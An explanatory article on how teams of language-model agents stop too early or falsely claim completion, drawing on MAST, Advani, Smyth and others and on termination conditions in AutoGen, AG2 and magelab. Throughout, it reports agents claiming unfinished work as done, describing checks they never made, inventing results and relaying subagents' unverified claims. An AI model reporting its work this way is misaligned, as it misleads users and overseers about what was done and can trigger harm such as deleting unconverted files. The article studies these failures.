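# Premature termination and false completion claims in teams of language-model agents

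## What counts as stopping too early or falsely claiming completion?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading files and running commands. It uses the result of each action to choose the next, until it stops or something stops it. Developers now often assign a team of several agents to one job. A team can stop before finishing the job, and it can report unfinished work as finished. Single agents do both too, but a team has more places where this can happen, because its members act on each other's reports and mostly do not see each other's work.

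To do any of this, the model needs software around it called the *harness* (some developers say "scaffold"), which carries its tool calls to the computer, returns the results and ends the run. The *transcript* is the record of every message, tool call and result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the *outcome*, which is the state of the world at the end of the run. In the guide's example, a flight-booking agent's transcript may end with the agent telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

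In many teams one agent, the *orchestrator*, divides the task, assigns the parts to *subagents* and usually writes the final report. A subagent usually has its own context (the text a model works from), so the orchestrator learns about the work from what the subagent sends back. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for teams in the company's coding tool, describes teams whose members communicate more. A lead agent puts tasks on a shared list, "teammates" take them, and all of them can write to each other. Each task is marked pending, in progress or completed. Marking a task "completed" is a *completion claim*, just as writing "all done" in a report would be, whether or not the work is finished.

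### An invented example

The following case is made up. An orchestrator, a coder and a tester have to convert 40 data files from an old format to a new one. The coder converts them, the tester opens the results and looks for errors, and the orchestrator reports to the user. When the run ends, the output folder holds 31 good files. (Real teams have this shape. Anthropic has described a planner, a generator and an evaluator that together built full-stack applications over sessions of several hours.)

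What went wrong depends on how the run ended and what each agent wrote about it, so the number 31 is not enough to identify the fault. There are at least four faults to look for.

### Four faults that come apart

*Premature termination* means ending a run before it has met its objectives. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as stopping before the task is fully complete, and pairs it with the opposite error, "termination miss", where an agent keeps taking steps after the task is complete. A run can end too early without any claim of completion, and MAST, the failure taxonomy in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), does not require a claim for its category of the same name. If the orchestrator ends the run at file 31 and writes nothing, it has terminated prematurely without making a false claim. *From Confident Closing to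 Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) set aside 3,120 runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, payment and shopping apps, because the agents had stopped midway without recording any status.

Advani studies *false success*, where an agent claims completion but the actual state of the files or database contradicts the claim. In the example, the orchestrator reports "all 40 files converted" when the folder contains only 31. False success often accompanies an early stop, but it can also happen without one. Halfway through the run, the coder might report a first batch of 20 files as done when only 17 are good. That claim is false even if the run continues and the tester finds the three bad files an hour later.

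Unlike false success, which concerns the result, an *overclaim* concerns the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a final response that reports work the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. Suppose the tester writes that it opened and checked all 31 converted files, but the transcript shows it opened only 12. The tester has overclaimed, even though the count of 31 is correct and the orchestrator may pass it to the user accurately. An overclaim can also accompany a good result, as when the coder finishes all 40 files without an error and the tester says it checked all 40 after opening 12.

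(Advani mentions a neighbouring category, "corrupt success", which is Cao and colleagues' name for runs that reach the right end state by the wrong procedure, for instance by skipping a required policy check. An overclaim can sit inside one of those too, but the two are not the same: an agent can break the procedure and report accurately what it did.)

A report can also be a false success without being an overclaim. Suppose the coder runs a conversion script on 40 files and the script prints "done" for each one, but nine of the output files are blank. The coder reports that it ran the script on all 40 files and that all of them are now in the new format. The report is a false success because it is wrong about the files, but it is not an overclaim because it agrees with everything in the coder's transcript. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (Huang, Ru and colleagues, 2026) describes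 a similar industrial case, in which a map server answered a request with HTTP 200, the web's code for success, but sent an error message instead of the map.

The last case is *passing on another agent's unchecked claim*. The coder tells the orchestrator that it has converted all 40 files, and the orchestrator repeats this to the user without looking in the folder. Nothing in the orchestrator's own transcript contradicts the report, and the coder's message supports it word for word. If the coder was wrong, the user gets a false report of success, but even if the coder was right, the orchestrator had no more reason to believe the claim.

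*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) reports unverified results among agents that act for different people or organisations. One lead agent filed a result with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" based on website text that another agent had quoted to it, without fetching any pages itself. The paper's taxonomy lists this separately from filing a result while a request to another agent is still open and from asserting actions that never took place. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

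When one agent relays another's claim, an evaluator has to decide whose transcript to check the report against. Smyth and colleagues add the subagents' file reading to the record of the run, so a file counts as opened if any agent opened it. This is fair to an orchestrator that delegated the reading. But if the orchestrator repeats a subagent's false report, that counts as an overclaim by the whole run, even though the orchestrator's only fault, judging by its own transcript, was trusting the subagent too easily. The label also doesn't identify which agent first made the false claim.

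### A notation for claims and results

Huang and colleagues, whose study appeared in October 2026, write the relation between claim and result with three symbols, each of which is 1 or 0 for a given run:

- C is 1 if the run claims completion.
- O is 1 if the final product passes an external check.
- R is 1 if the run ends in a refusal or a bounded stop that the rules of the task explicitly permit, and the system carries it out correctly.

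From these they define

false success = C(1 − O)

correct resolution = (C and O) or R

A run counts as a false success only when it claims completion (C = 1) but the product does not pass (O = 0). It counts as correctly resolved if it claims completion and the product passes, or if it stops in a permitted way.

The check that determines O must come from outside the team. Huang and colleagues call it the external oracle and distinguish it from the runtime verifier, which is the system's own checking while it runs. In the example, the tester is the runtime verifier, and the oracle could be a script that opens each of the 40 files after the team has stopped. If the tester's approval determined O, a tester that approved everything would reduce the measured rate of false success to zero.

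Here is the invented example under different endings. In every row where O is 0, the folder holds 31 good files.

| How the run ends | C | O | R | False success | Correct resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator stops and writes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It reports 31 of 40 and lists the other nine, which are damaged; the instructions say to stop and list damaged files | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
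| It reports 31 of 40 and lists the other nine, which are fine; the instructions ask for all 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It reports all 40 converted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All 40 files are good, but no agent says so | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 40 files are good and the orchestrator says so; the tester reports checks it never made | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A team may be unable to use finished work that no agent has marked as complete, which is a reason to score the row with 40 good files and no claim strictly. Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes fail to mark tasks as completed, which blocks the tasks that depend on them. Huang and colleagues ran into the same case. In a trial pass, their metric counted a correct product with an unsuccessful run report as a correct resolution, and they fixed the definition before the run whose results they published.

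The last row shows a limit of the notation. C, O and R describe the end of a run, so the tester's imaginary checks do not change them, and they would be the same whether the orchestrator had looked in the folder or simply believed the coder. Someone has to read the transcript to find overclaims and relayed claims.

C can also be hard to score as 0 or 1. It is easy to read off when an agent writes "success" into a status field, but harder to judge from free text. Suppose the orchestrator's whole report reads "The converted files are in the output folder." This is true of the 31 files, it mentions no gap, and most users would take it to mean that the job is finished. Smyth and colleagues call such a report an *omission*, which falls between an *admission* (the agent discloses the gap) and an overclaim (it explicitly denies one), and they count both omissions and overclaims as misleading. Advani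 sorted the closing messages of 1,730 failed customer-service runs by their wording and had to leave 361 as ambiguous, because they matched the patterns for both a completion claim and an honest failure, or for neither. Any published rate of false success depends on how cases like these are classified.

### Why the definitions leave out intent

None of these definitions depends on whether the agent meant to deceive. Suppose a coder reports "all 40 files converted" when the folder contains only 31. It may have lost count in a long session, trusted a script's output, or produced the kind of closing line that its training had rewarded. The report and the folder would be the same in each case. Smyth and colleagues chose to check the report against the transcript so that their test would require no inference about intent.

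A recorded claim of success sometimes reflects hardly any intent. Advani found that two of the four agent designs in the AppWorld data record "success" whenever they finish, whatever the outcome. Advani left both designs out of the count because a field that always has the same value is not a self-assessment.

In other cases the question makes sense, but an outsider cannot answer it. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe an agent on an antitrust matter that listed an expert's report and a data file as "not provided". Other agents had both documents, but the lead agent had never contacted them. Without logs of what happened in each agent's environment, they say, an observer cannot tell such a statement from deliberate deception. Logs help because they show what an agent had seen when it wrote the statement, but they don't record its motive.

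Because the definition leaves out intent, a count of false successes doesn't show what caused them. This is a drawback, since an agent that misread a script's output probably needs a different remedy from one that has learned to make its work sound finished.

### The honest stop

If an agent converts 31 of 40 files, the user still has nine to convert whether or not the agent reports them, but a user who is told that all 40 are converted has no reason to look for the nine. In one of Advani's examples, an airline agent tells a customer about a $686 refund to their card. The database has no record of the refund, but a customer who hears about it will stop asking for the money.

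In a team, a claim of completion may go next to another agent or to the harness. Claude Code, the tool that runs Anthropic's agent teams, automatically unblocks a task when a teammate completes the tasks it depends on. Suppose the task waiting on the conversion is to delete the 40 originals. That task stays blocked if the coder honestly reports that the conversion is unfinished. If the coder falsely marks the conversion "completed", the deletion can go ahead, and the nine files that were never converted are lost.

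An agent that honestly reports stopping early still hasn't completed the job. Huang and colleagues never count a refusal as a completion, and they report the two separately because a system that refused every task would otherwise look useful. Honest agents also don't necessarily do more of the work. In Smyth and colleagues' file-review tests, agents missed more of the planted defects in runs where they admitted partial coverage than in runs where they falsely claimed full coverage. The admission does, however, warn the user that defects may remain in the unread files.

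Whether an honest stop also counts as a correct resolution depends on R, which the rules of the task fix in advance. If a team stops at 31 because its instructions tell it to stop at damaged files, R counts the stop as correct, even though a literal reading of "premature termination" would unfairly include it because the team ended before meeting its objectives. R does not count the stop as correct if an orchestrator stops at 31 with nine readable files and plenty of budget left, and says so. That report is honest, so the formula for false success gives 0, but the team has still failed to do what the user asked.

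## How does a team decide that it has finished, and how is the signal misread?

A run ends when the harness detects that a *termination condition* has been met. The developer sets this rule in advance, for example to stop when a certain word appears in a message or when an hour has passed. In the invented case of the 40 files, the user wants the team to stop when all 40 are in the new format. The common termination conditions instead test something that software can check more easily, such as the text of a message or the length of a queue, so each of them can be met while nine files remain unconverted.

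### A keyword in a message

ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company, ends its conversations with a keyword. It splits a project into sub-tasks and gives each one to a pair of agents, who talk until one of them writes a fixed marker. Either agent can write it, as *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* explains, so the agent that takes the instructions can close a discussion that the agent giving them would have continued. The MAST researchers saw ChatDev's chief product officer end discussions with its chief executive before the two had dealt with all the constraints. (They later gave the superior role the last word.)

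AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agent teams, supplies the keyword rule as a ready-made component. Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions*, the reference page for these components, describes one called `TextMentionTermination`, which ends a conversation "if a specific text is mentioned". "Mentioned" is the right word, because the component searches for the text and nothing else. An agent can set it off by talking about the keyword:

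```
keyword = "TERMINATE"

after each agent's response:
    for message in messages since the last check:
        if keyword in message.text:
            end the run

# The coder now sends this progress report:
message.text = "31 of 40 files converted. I will write
                TERMINATE when all 40 are done."
# The keyword is in the text, so the run ends.
```

An optional setting, `sources`, limits the search to messages from named agents. If the developer lists only the orchestrator, the coder's report will not end the run, but a message from the orchestrator such as "Nobody writes TERMINATE until the tester has opened all 40 files" still will. Agents have ordinary reasons to mention a marker before the work is finished. In a mathematics team that the MAST researchers studied, one agent kept reminding the other to put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, the typesetting command for a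 box. A search of all messages for `\boxed{}` would have stopped the team at the first reminder.

The result also depends on when the check runs and which messages it covers. In an earlier edition of its AutoGen tutorial, Microsoft explains that a team calls its termination condition once after each agent's response and passes it only the messages since the last call. One response can contain several messages. If the coder writes the keyword in the first and discovers nine blank files in the third, the search still finds the keyword and the run ends. An objection that the tester raised two turns earlier isn't among the new messages.

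AG2, a framework that split off from AutoGen's code in November 2024, had a similar rule in its older interface. AG2's *Ending a chat* gives an example in which an agent ends the conversation when it receives a message containing "DONE!". The code converts the message to capitals before searching it, so "Nearly done!" also matches. By default the agent would then ask a person for input, but developers could switch that off for unattended runs, and the chat would end immediately. AG2 has since removed this interface and tells developers not to use it, so the example applies only to teams running old versions.

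A stricter search would prevent most of these accidents. For example, it could accept the keyword only from the orchestrator and only when it appears alone on the last line. This would not help when the orchestrator uses the keyword to declare the task finished too early, with 31 files in the folder.

The instructions can also give one keyword two meanings. The MAST researchers built a version of the mathematics team in which only a verifier could end the conversation, by writing SOLUTION_FOUND and the answer. They also instructed it to write SOLUTION_FOUND with the answer "None" if the problem lacked necessary information. A count of solved problems based on this keyword would therefore include problems that the verifier had judged unsolvable.

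### A "finish" call by the orchestrator

Developers can avoid the quoting problem by making the signal a tool call, since writing about a tool does not run it. Microsoft's `FunctionCallTermination` condition stops the run when an agent produces the result of a function with a given name. If the developer gives that function only to the orchestrator, no subagent can end the run.

The condition tests only whether the function ran, so a call made without good reason still ends the run. The orchestrator may make such a call because it has misread a subagent's report. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* gives an example from HyperAgent, a software-engineering team in which a planner directs several specialised agents. The agent responsible for running code wrote that the output above was "just an example", but the planner thanked it for running the test and treated the tests as passed.

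An orchestrator may also lack a clear sign that the work is finished. The MAST researchers built a team for AppWorld in which a supervisor talks separately to one specialist for each app, and this team frequently stopped too early. They suggest that the layout may be partly responsible, because the supervisor has no predefined workflow and the stopping conditions are less obvious. In an assembly-line layout, the last agent's output marks the end. The researchers did not test their explanation by changing the layout.

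AutoGen also accepts a developer-written function that receives the latest messages and ends the run if it returns true. Such a function could open the output folder and count the good files, which would bring the stopping rule much closer to what the user wants. But the developer has to write that check for each kind of task, whereas a keyword or a finish call works for any task without changes.

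### Empty queues

Some harnesses can end a run without an agent announcing that the work is finished. One is magelab, which Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) released in *Aligning AI Teams* and used to compare teams with single agents. Each agent in magelab has a queue of events, which are either tasks for that agent or messages from other agents. The agent takes an event, calls the model and runs any tools the model requests. When the model ends its turn, the agent takes the next event or, if its queue is empty, waits for one. The run ends at *quiescence*, when all the queues are empty.

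No agent can bring this about alone, since any event in another agent's queue keeps the run going. But an empty queue shows only that no event is waiting. The team may have done all the work, or part of the work may never have become an event:

```
plan = ["convert files 1-31", "convert files 32-40"]

orchestrator hands plan[0] to coder
orchestrator ends its turn       # it forgets plan[1]

coder converts files 1-31
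coder reports "files 1-31 done" to orchestrator
coder ends its turn

orchestrator reads the report
orchestrator ends its turn

if every queue is empty:
    end the run                  # files 32-40 were never in a queue
```

No agent in this example made a false claim. The coder did everything it was asked to do and reported it accurately, and the orchestrator reported nothing. Both parts of the plan may even be written in a shared file, but the harness counts events and doesn't read the plan. A shared task list like the one in Claude Code would help if the harness also kept running while any task was pending, but it wouldn't catch a task that the orchestrator never wrote down.

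An agent that is waiting also leaves its queue empty. In another HyperAgent run, the team failed to reproduce a bug, and the planner decided to "Wait for the user's response". If no user is there, a rule that ends runs when the queues are empty will end this one as if it had finished. The same happens if the coder waits for the orchestrator to choose a format while the orchestrator waits for the coder's files.

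### Limits on turns and time

Any of these signals can fail to arrive, so developers usually add a limit. AutoGen can stop a team after a set number of messages, counting the one that states the task. AG2's older interface could limit how many times in a row an agent replied automatically. In magelab, a run can also end at a wall-clock timeout, or after a set number of rounds if the agents work in rounds.

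The harness triggers the limit by itself and checks only a count or a clock, so it stops a team that needs ten more minutes for the last nine files just as it stops one stuck in a loop. The right number of rounds also depends on the task. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three models discussing a question converged after an average of 2.0 rounds on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but needed 4.1 on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition. A limit of four rounds would waste time on most of the school problems and cut off many of the competition problems.

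Reaching a limit becomes a completion claim if other software records every ended run as a success, as two of the agent designs in Advani's AppWorld data did. It therefore helps to log which condition ended the run.

### Stopping too soon and failing to stop

Making it harder for a team to stop too soon can make it more likely that the team fails to stop. If a run can end only when the orchestrator writes an exact keyword on a line of its own, an orchestrator that forgets the keyword will keep a finished team talking. Bi and colleagues express the two errors as formal conditions on the record of a run. Slightly simplified, they are:

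termination miss: there is a final output n such that |N_post| > 0 and continued(n, N_post)

premature termination: not goalMet(output_last, endReq(H))

In the condition for a termination miss, N_post is the set of steps the agent took after its final output, and "continued" is a judgement about whether those steps contain further activity, such as reasoning or tool calls. In the condition for premature termination, H is the whole history of the run. The function endReq extracts the end requirements from the first step that states any, along with any labels the answer must carry, such as "Exact Answer". goalMet is a judgement about whether the last output satisfies those requirements. A language model can make both judgements by answering yes or no.

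One run can meet the conditions for both a termination miss and premature termination, because the first doesn't depend on the quality of the answer and the second doesn't depend on how much the team did after an earlier answer. Taken literally, the condition for a termination miss also includes an orchestrator that writes its report and then opens the folder to check it, though many users would welcome that check.

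The formula for premature termination compares the requirements with the last output, which in the running example is a report. This leaves a gap that matters more for false completion, because the report may be false. Suppose the instructions are to convert all 40 files and state how many were converted. The report "40 files converted" appears to satisfy them even if the folder contains only 31 converted files, unless the judge has other evidence. A team that stops early could therefore pass by falsely claiming to have finished, while a team that honestly reports 31 would fail.

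MAST also separates the two errors. Its mode 1.5, "unaware of termination conditions", mostly describes teams that run on too long. It is defined as a failure to recognise or understand the criteria that should end the agents' interaction, "potentially leading to unnecessary continuation". The label is easy to misread as describing an agent that stops early because it doesn't know what "finished" means.

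In the published example, from the mathematics team, a problem about ribbon for gift bows left out the quantities needed to solve it. One agent correctly replied that the problem could not be solved. The other told it to continue, got the same reply, and told it to continue again. The MAST researchers counted the solution as correct, and the failure was that the conversation continued. The original prompt required a boxed answer but provided no way to mark a problem as unsolvable, which helps explain why the conversation continued. In a revised prompt, the researchers told the agent to box the word "None" when data were missing. Without a separate signal for unsolvable problems, a team may continue until a limit ends the run.

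MAST lists premature termination separately from mode 1.5, as mode 3.1. The frequency of mode 3.1 alone is the right figure for how often teams stop too early. Adding mode 1.5 would mix runs that stopped too soon with runs that went on too long, and would count a run twice if it carried both labels.

### Agreement among agents

When several agents work on the same question, the harness can stop them once enough of them give the same answer, so no agent can trigger the stop alone. The harness checks whether the answers match, not whether they are correct, so it can stop the team when the agents agree on a wrong answer.

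Ruan and colleagues give an example of three agents working on a math problem whose answer is 13. In one round the agents answer 17, 17 and 13. A simple majority rule would stop there and return 17. If the agents instead read each other's reasoning and answer again, one finds its error and the answers become 13, 17 and 13, so the majority is now correct.

Protocols such as Paxos and Raft let a group of machines agree on a value, which becomes permanent once a majority has accepted it. Ruan and colleagues point out that this permanence doesn't carry over to language-model agents, because an agent may change its answer when it sees new reasoning. They showed a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, the work of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, on 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The small model changed 64 of its answers, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. A vote count taken before that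 exchange would have been a poor guide to the vote after it.

Their proposal, a protocol called Aegean, requires an agreement to last. It has two settings. The quorum α is the number of agents that must give the same answer, and the stability horizon β is the number of consecutive rounds for which they must do so:

stop at round r with answer s if at least α agents gave s in every round from r − β + 1 to r

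Suppose a team has three agents and both settings are 2, and two agents answer 17 in round 1. In round 2 the majority moves to 13, so the count for 13 starts at one. If 13 keeps its majority in round 3, the count reaches two and the team stops. With β = 1, the team would have stopped in round 1 with the wrong answer, 17.

On GSM8K, the team got about 85% of problems right with β = 1 and about 98% with β = 2. Raising β to 3 or 4 took longer and didn't improve accuracy. The quorum had a similar effect when five models worked on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Accuracy was near zero when any single answer could end the run, and about 43% when three agents had to agree. Requiring four or five to agree didn't raise it further. So one extra round of confirmation and a simple majority gave most of the benefit, at least on these problems.

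Ruan and colleagues also prove that the quality of Aegean's answers never falls from one output to the next. The proof assumes that an agent that reads a set of solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their own data count against this as a general rule. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1 solved 70% of the problems by itself. Reading its work raised the small model's score from 3% to 54.4%, but under the assumption the score should have reached at least 70%. This weakens the guarantee, though it doesn't affect the measured gains.

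A more serious problem is that a wrong answer can be stable. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 team discussions on questions in fields such as medicine, finance and programming. In most of the non-programming tasks, the agents first answered independently and stated their confidence, then read each other's answers and revised their own until they agreed or reached a limit of five rounds. Across six datasets, the initial majority was wrong in about 61% of discussions, and only about a third of those ended with the right answer. Correct initial majorities usually survived. When a minority started with the right answer, the group overrode it more than twice as often as the minority prevailed. A stability horizon filters out majorities that dissolve after an exchange, but not wrong majorities that persist.

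Pitre and colleagues call it *premature consensus* when agents converge too early, or follow the majority, without independently checking the answer. They found it in 59.6% of 3,211 discussions that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. They also compared failed discussions with 500 successful ones from the six non-programming datasets, and found premature consensus in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes.

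This gap is probably overstated. The labels for the failed discussions came from a procedure for finding explanations of a failure, while the labels for the successful ones came from a model that was not told the outcome. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge the difference and interpret only large gaps. They also built a smaller set of 304 discussions, pairing a correct and an incorrect discussion of each question, and had a model label all of them without being told the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect discussions. Agreement without checking therefore seems to be common, but it is much less clear that it distinguishes discussions that fail from those that succeed.

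Quick agreement was even a fairly good sign in their data, since discussions that ended after one round were right 82.1% of the time, against 46.4% for longer ones. This is probably because easy questions produce immediate agreement, so forcing a second round would not necessarily have hurt the first group or helped the second.

The agents' confidence would not make a good stopping rule either, because it distinguished right from wrong less well at the end of a discussion, when the harness would have used it, than at the start. Between the first round and the last, confidence rose by an average of 5.54 points, to 93.10, in discussions that ended correctly and by 10.49 points, to 89.34, in those that ended incorrectly. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from almost nine points to less than four.

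Both studies of agreement used tasks that end in a short answer or a piece of code. Pitre and colleagues say their data do not fully capture long tasks in which agents work mainly through files and tools. A team converting 40 files would have to agree on a statement such as "all 40 are done", and its agents can agree on that for several rounds without any of them opening the folder.

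## How common are these failures in recorded team runs?

The largest labelled collection of team runs comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the paper that introduced MAST, and contains 1,642 transcripts from seven open-source systems. Premature termination made up 6.2% of all the failures that the researchers labelled. The share of runs that stopped too early was probably at least twice as high.

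### How the MAST researchers built their categories

Six experts read 150 transcripts from five of the systems without starting from a list of expected failures. They noted whatever seemed to go wrong and grouped similar notes, continuing until further transcripts showed no new kinds of failure. The transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them.

Three annotators then tested whether people could apply the resulting definitions consistently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

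κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of labels on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the proportion expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters for rare failures. If two annotators each marked a failure mode as present in a random 10% of transcripts, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but kappa would be 0.

The first version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, from March 2025, reports the annotators' agreement in each round. On the first five transcripts, kappa was only 0.24. The annotators then rewrote, merged and split definitions, and reached 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five. The 0.88 in the final paper is the average of those two rounds. This is strong agreement, but it was measured on only ten transcripts, and the annotators had spent hours settling the definitions together. In a later round, on two systems that had not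 been used to build the taxonomy, kappa was 0.79.

MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. The three verification modes are premature termination, "no or incomplete verification" (the team skips some or all of the checks), and "incorrect verification" (the team checks inadequately).

None of MAST's 14 failure modes is a false completion claim. An orchestrator that reports "all 40 files converted" when the folder holds 31 would probably get a verification label, but so would one that skipped the check and happened to be right. The same labels also don't distinguish claims that one agent relays from another. Shekkizhar and colleagues matched their own taxonomy to MAST's and judged "no or incomplete verification" the closest match for filing a result based on unchecked corroboration. They found no MAST counterpart for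 an agent that confidently reports existing material as missing.

### Which runs are in the collection

To label the whole collection, the researchers gave each transcript to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, with the definitions and some worked examples. It marked each failure mode as present or absent. Compared with the human labels, its precision was 0.83 and its recall 0.77, meaning that about 83% of the failures it marked were real and it found about 77% of the real ones. If these figures held for the whole collection, o1 would have undercounted slightly, marking about 100 failures for every 108 real ones. But they are averages over all the modes and come from about ten transcripts, so they don't show how well o1 recognises premature termination.

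The seven systems contributed very unequal numbers of runs:

| System | What the agents worked on | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | Mathematics and general-knowledge questions | 597 |
| MetaGPT | Small programs | 430 |
| ChatDev | Small programs | 330 |
| Magentic-One | Questions that need web and file work | 195 |
| AppWorld | Tasks in email, music and other apps | 30 |
| HyperAgent | Bug fixes in existing code | 30 |
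| OpenManus | Small programs | 30 |

The first three systems supplied 83% of the runs, so any overall percentage mostly reflects pairs of agents solving short problems and simulated software companies writing games like chess or Sudoku. These runs are rather different from those of a team that works for hours on someone's real files.

### Shares of labels and shares of runs

In the final paper, premature termination has 6.2%, no or incomplete verification 8.2% and incorrect verification 9.1%. The verification category therefore has 23.5%, system design has 44.2% and misalignment between agents 32.3%. These add up to 100%. One run can have several failures or none, so shares of runs would have no reason to add up to 100%, and the paper's percentages must be shares of labels. (The paper's caption calls them the "prevalence" of each mode, which doesn't help.)

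Since o1 marks a mode at most once per run, the conversion is simple:

share of runs with a mode = share of labels × average number of labels per run

The paper doesn't give the average for all 1,642 runs. It does give full counts for 400 of them, in which ChatDev and MetaGPT wrote programs using two openly available models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the much weaker CodeLlama-7b. Adding up those counts shows how far the two measures can diverge:

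| System and model (100 runs each) | All labels | Runs with premature termination | Premature termination as share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, Qwen | 293 | 1 | 0.3% |
| MetaGPT, Qwen | 213 | 47 | 22.1% |
| ChatDev, CodeLlama | 801 | 25 | 3.1% |
| MetaGPT, CodeLlama | 580 | 26 | 4.5% |

Across the 400 runs, premature termination makes up 5% of the labels but appears in 25% of the runs. In the third row, a quarter of the runs stopped too early, but premature termination makes up only 3.1% of the labels because there were so many other failures. A team could lower this share of labels just by failing more often in other ways.

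Readers can calculate the shares of runs directly from the underlying labels. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* provides these for 1,242 runs, with each mode marked present or absent. The full collection has exactly 400 more runs, which may well be the ones in the table above.

### Did the shares change between versions?

They fell. The March 2025 version covered 151 runs of five systems and gave 8.6% for premature termination, 9.2% for no or incomplete verification and 13.6% for incorrect verification. The category as a whole had 31.4%, against 23.5% in the final version of October 2025. (The final paper still prints the old percentages in a diagram of its method, so both sets appear under the same title.)

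The researchers added runs, systems, tasks and models, and the new mix has more of other failures, so this change is not evidence that teams got better at checking their work. The share of mode 1.5, which mostly covers running on too long, nearly doubled. Weak models also affect the shares more because their runs get more labels. A CodeLlama run in ChatDev adds eight labels on average, while a Qwen run adds three. In a subset with 30 runs from each of the seven systems, the verification category accounts for 21.3% of labels.

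The early percentages allow a rough estimate of the share of runs with each failure. They all match whole numbers out of 382, which suggests that the 151 runs had 382 labels, or about 2.5 per run. If so, premature termination appeared in 33 runs (22%) and incorrect verification in 52 (34%). The 22% is close to the 25% for the open models, but this is probably a coincidence because individual rows in the table range from 1% to 47%.

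### Differences between systems

In MAST, the AppWorld team stands out for stopping too early. The researchers tentatively attribute this to its star layout, which has a supervisor at the centre. Magentic-One also has a star layout, but they don't single it out for early stops. This is slight evidence against the explanation, although the two teams had different tasks. HyperAgent's main problems were repeated steps and incorrect verification, and OpenManus tended to repeat steps. These profiles come from 30 runs per system.

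A comparison of MetaGPT and ChatDev is better controlled, because both systems simulate a software company and used GPT-4o on the same 100 programming tasks. MetaGPT had 1.56 times as many verification failures as ChatDev, but 60–68% fewer failures in the other two categories. The researchers attribute these differences to the systems' designs. MetaGPT gives its agents written operating procedures, which seem to keep them to their roles and instructions, while ChatDev has separate phases for reviewing and testing.

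The ratio of MetaGPT's verification failures to ChatDev's depends heavily on the model. With Qwen, MetaGPT had 130 and ChatDev had 29, a ratio of 4.5. With CodeLlama, MetaGPT had fewer than ChatDev, 137 to 161. A testing phase may not help much if the model is too weak to use it.

The Qwen runs also show how much the surrounding system can affect the way a run ends. ChatDev and MetaGPT used the same model on the same tasks, but o1 marked 94 of ChatDev's 100 runs as unaware of the termination conditions and one as ending prematurely. It marked 3 MetaGPT runs as unaware of the conditions and 47 as ending prematurely.

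MetaGPT had more verification failures than ChatDev but completed more of its tasks, 66% against 25% in the paper's first version. The researchers also had o1 label runs without showing it whether they had succeeded. These labels put incorrect verification in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed ones. For MetaGPT the figures were 17% and 28%. Premature termination appeared in about 5% of the failed runs and none of the successful ones. The groups seem to have been small, between about 10 and 20 runs each, so the exact gaps mean little. But a count of verification failures would overstate the number of false successes, because some runs succeeded despite incorrect verification.

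### How reliable are labels from a model?

The measured frequency of these failures depends heavily on which model labels the transcripts. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) asked other models to reproduce MAST's labels and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Five open models or model families scored between 14 and 38, while the MAST researchers report the equivalent of 80 for o1. The comparison isn't quite fair, because o1's score comes from a few transcripts that the experts had used to work out their definitions. Still, the gap is large enough that a difference between two annotators' counts shouldn't be read as a trend.

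Accuracy overstates how well a model finds failures, because most failure modes are absent from most runs and the model is scored correct each time it marks an absent mode as absent. The MAST paper reports 94% accuracy for o1. In the *EDGE* tests, Google's Gemma-3-27B was 69% accurate but found fewer than 6% of the failures.

*MAESTRO* (2026) gave three model judges only a team's final response and the correct answer. The judges often agreed on whether the run had succeeded but disagreed substantially on the type of failure. They might have agreed more on the type if they had seen full transcripts.

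### Inside 95 failed runs

MAST's labels describe what a failure looked like. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. They examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, 88 from Who&When, a public collection of failed team runs on research questions, and seven from MAST's human-labelled transcripts.

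The error behind the failure usually came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the Who&When runs. The failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 42% of the 95 cases an agent had made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 26% it had made something up, such as a lookup result or a check it never performed. In 13 runs the problem arose before work on the task began, in ten of them because a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. A tester on such a team can check the work properly and still approve an answer to the wrong question.

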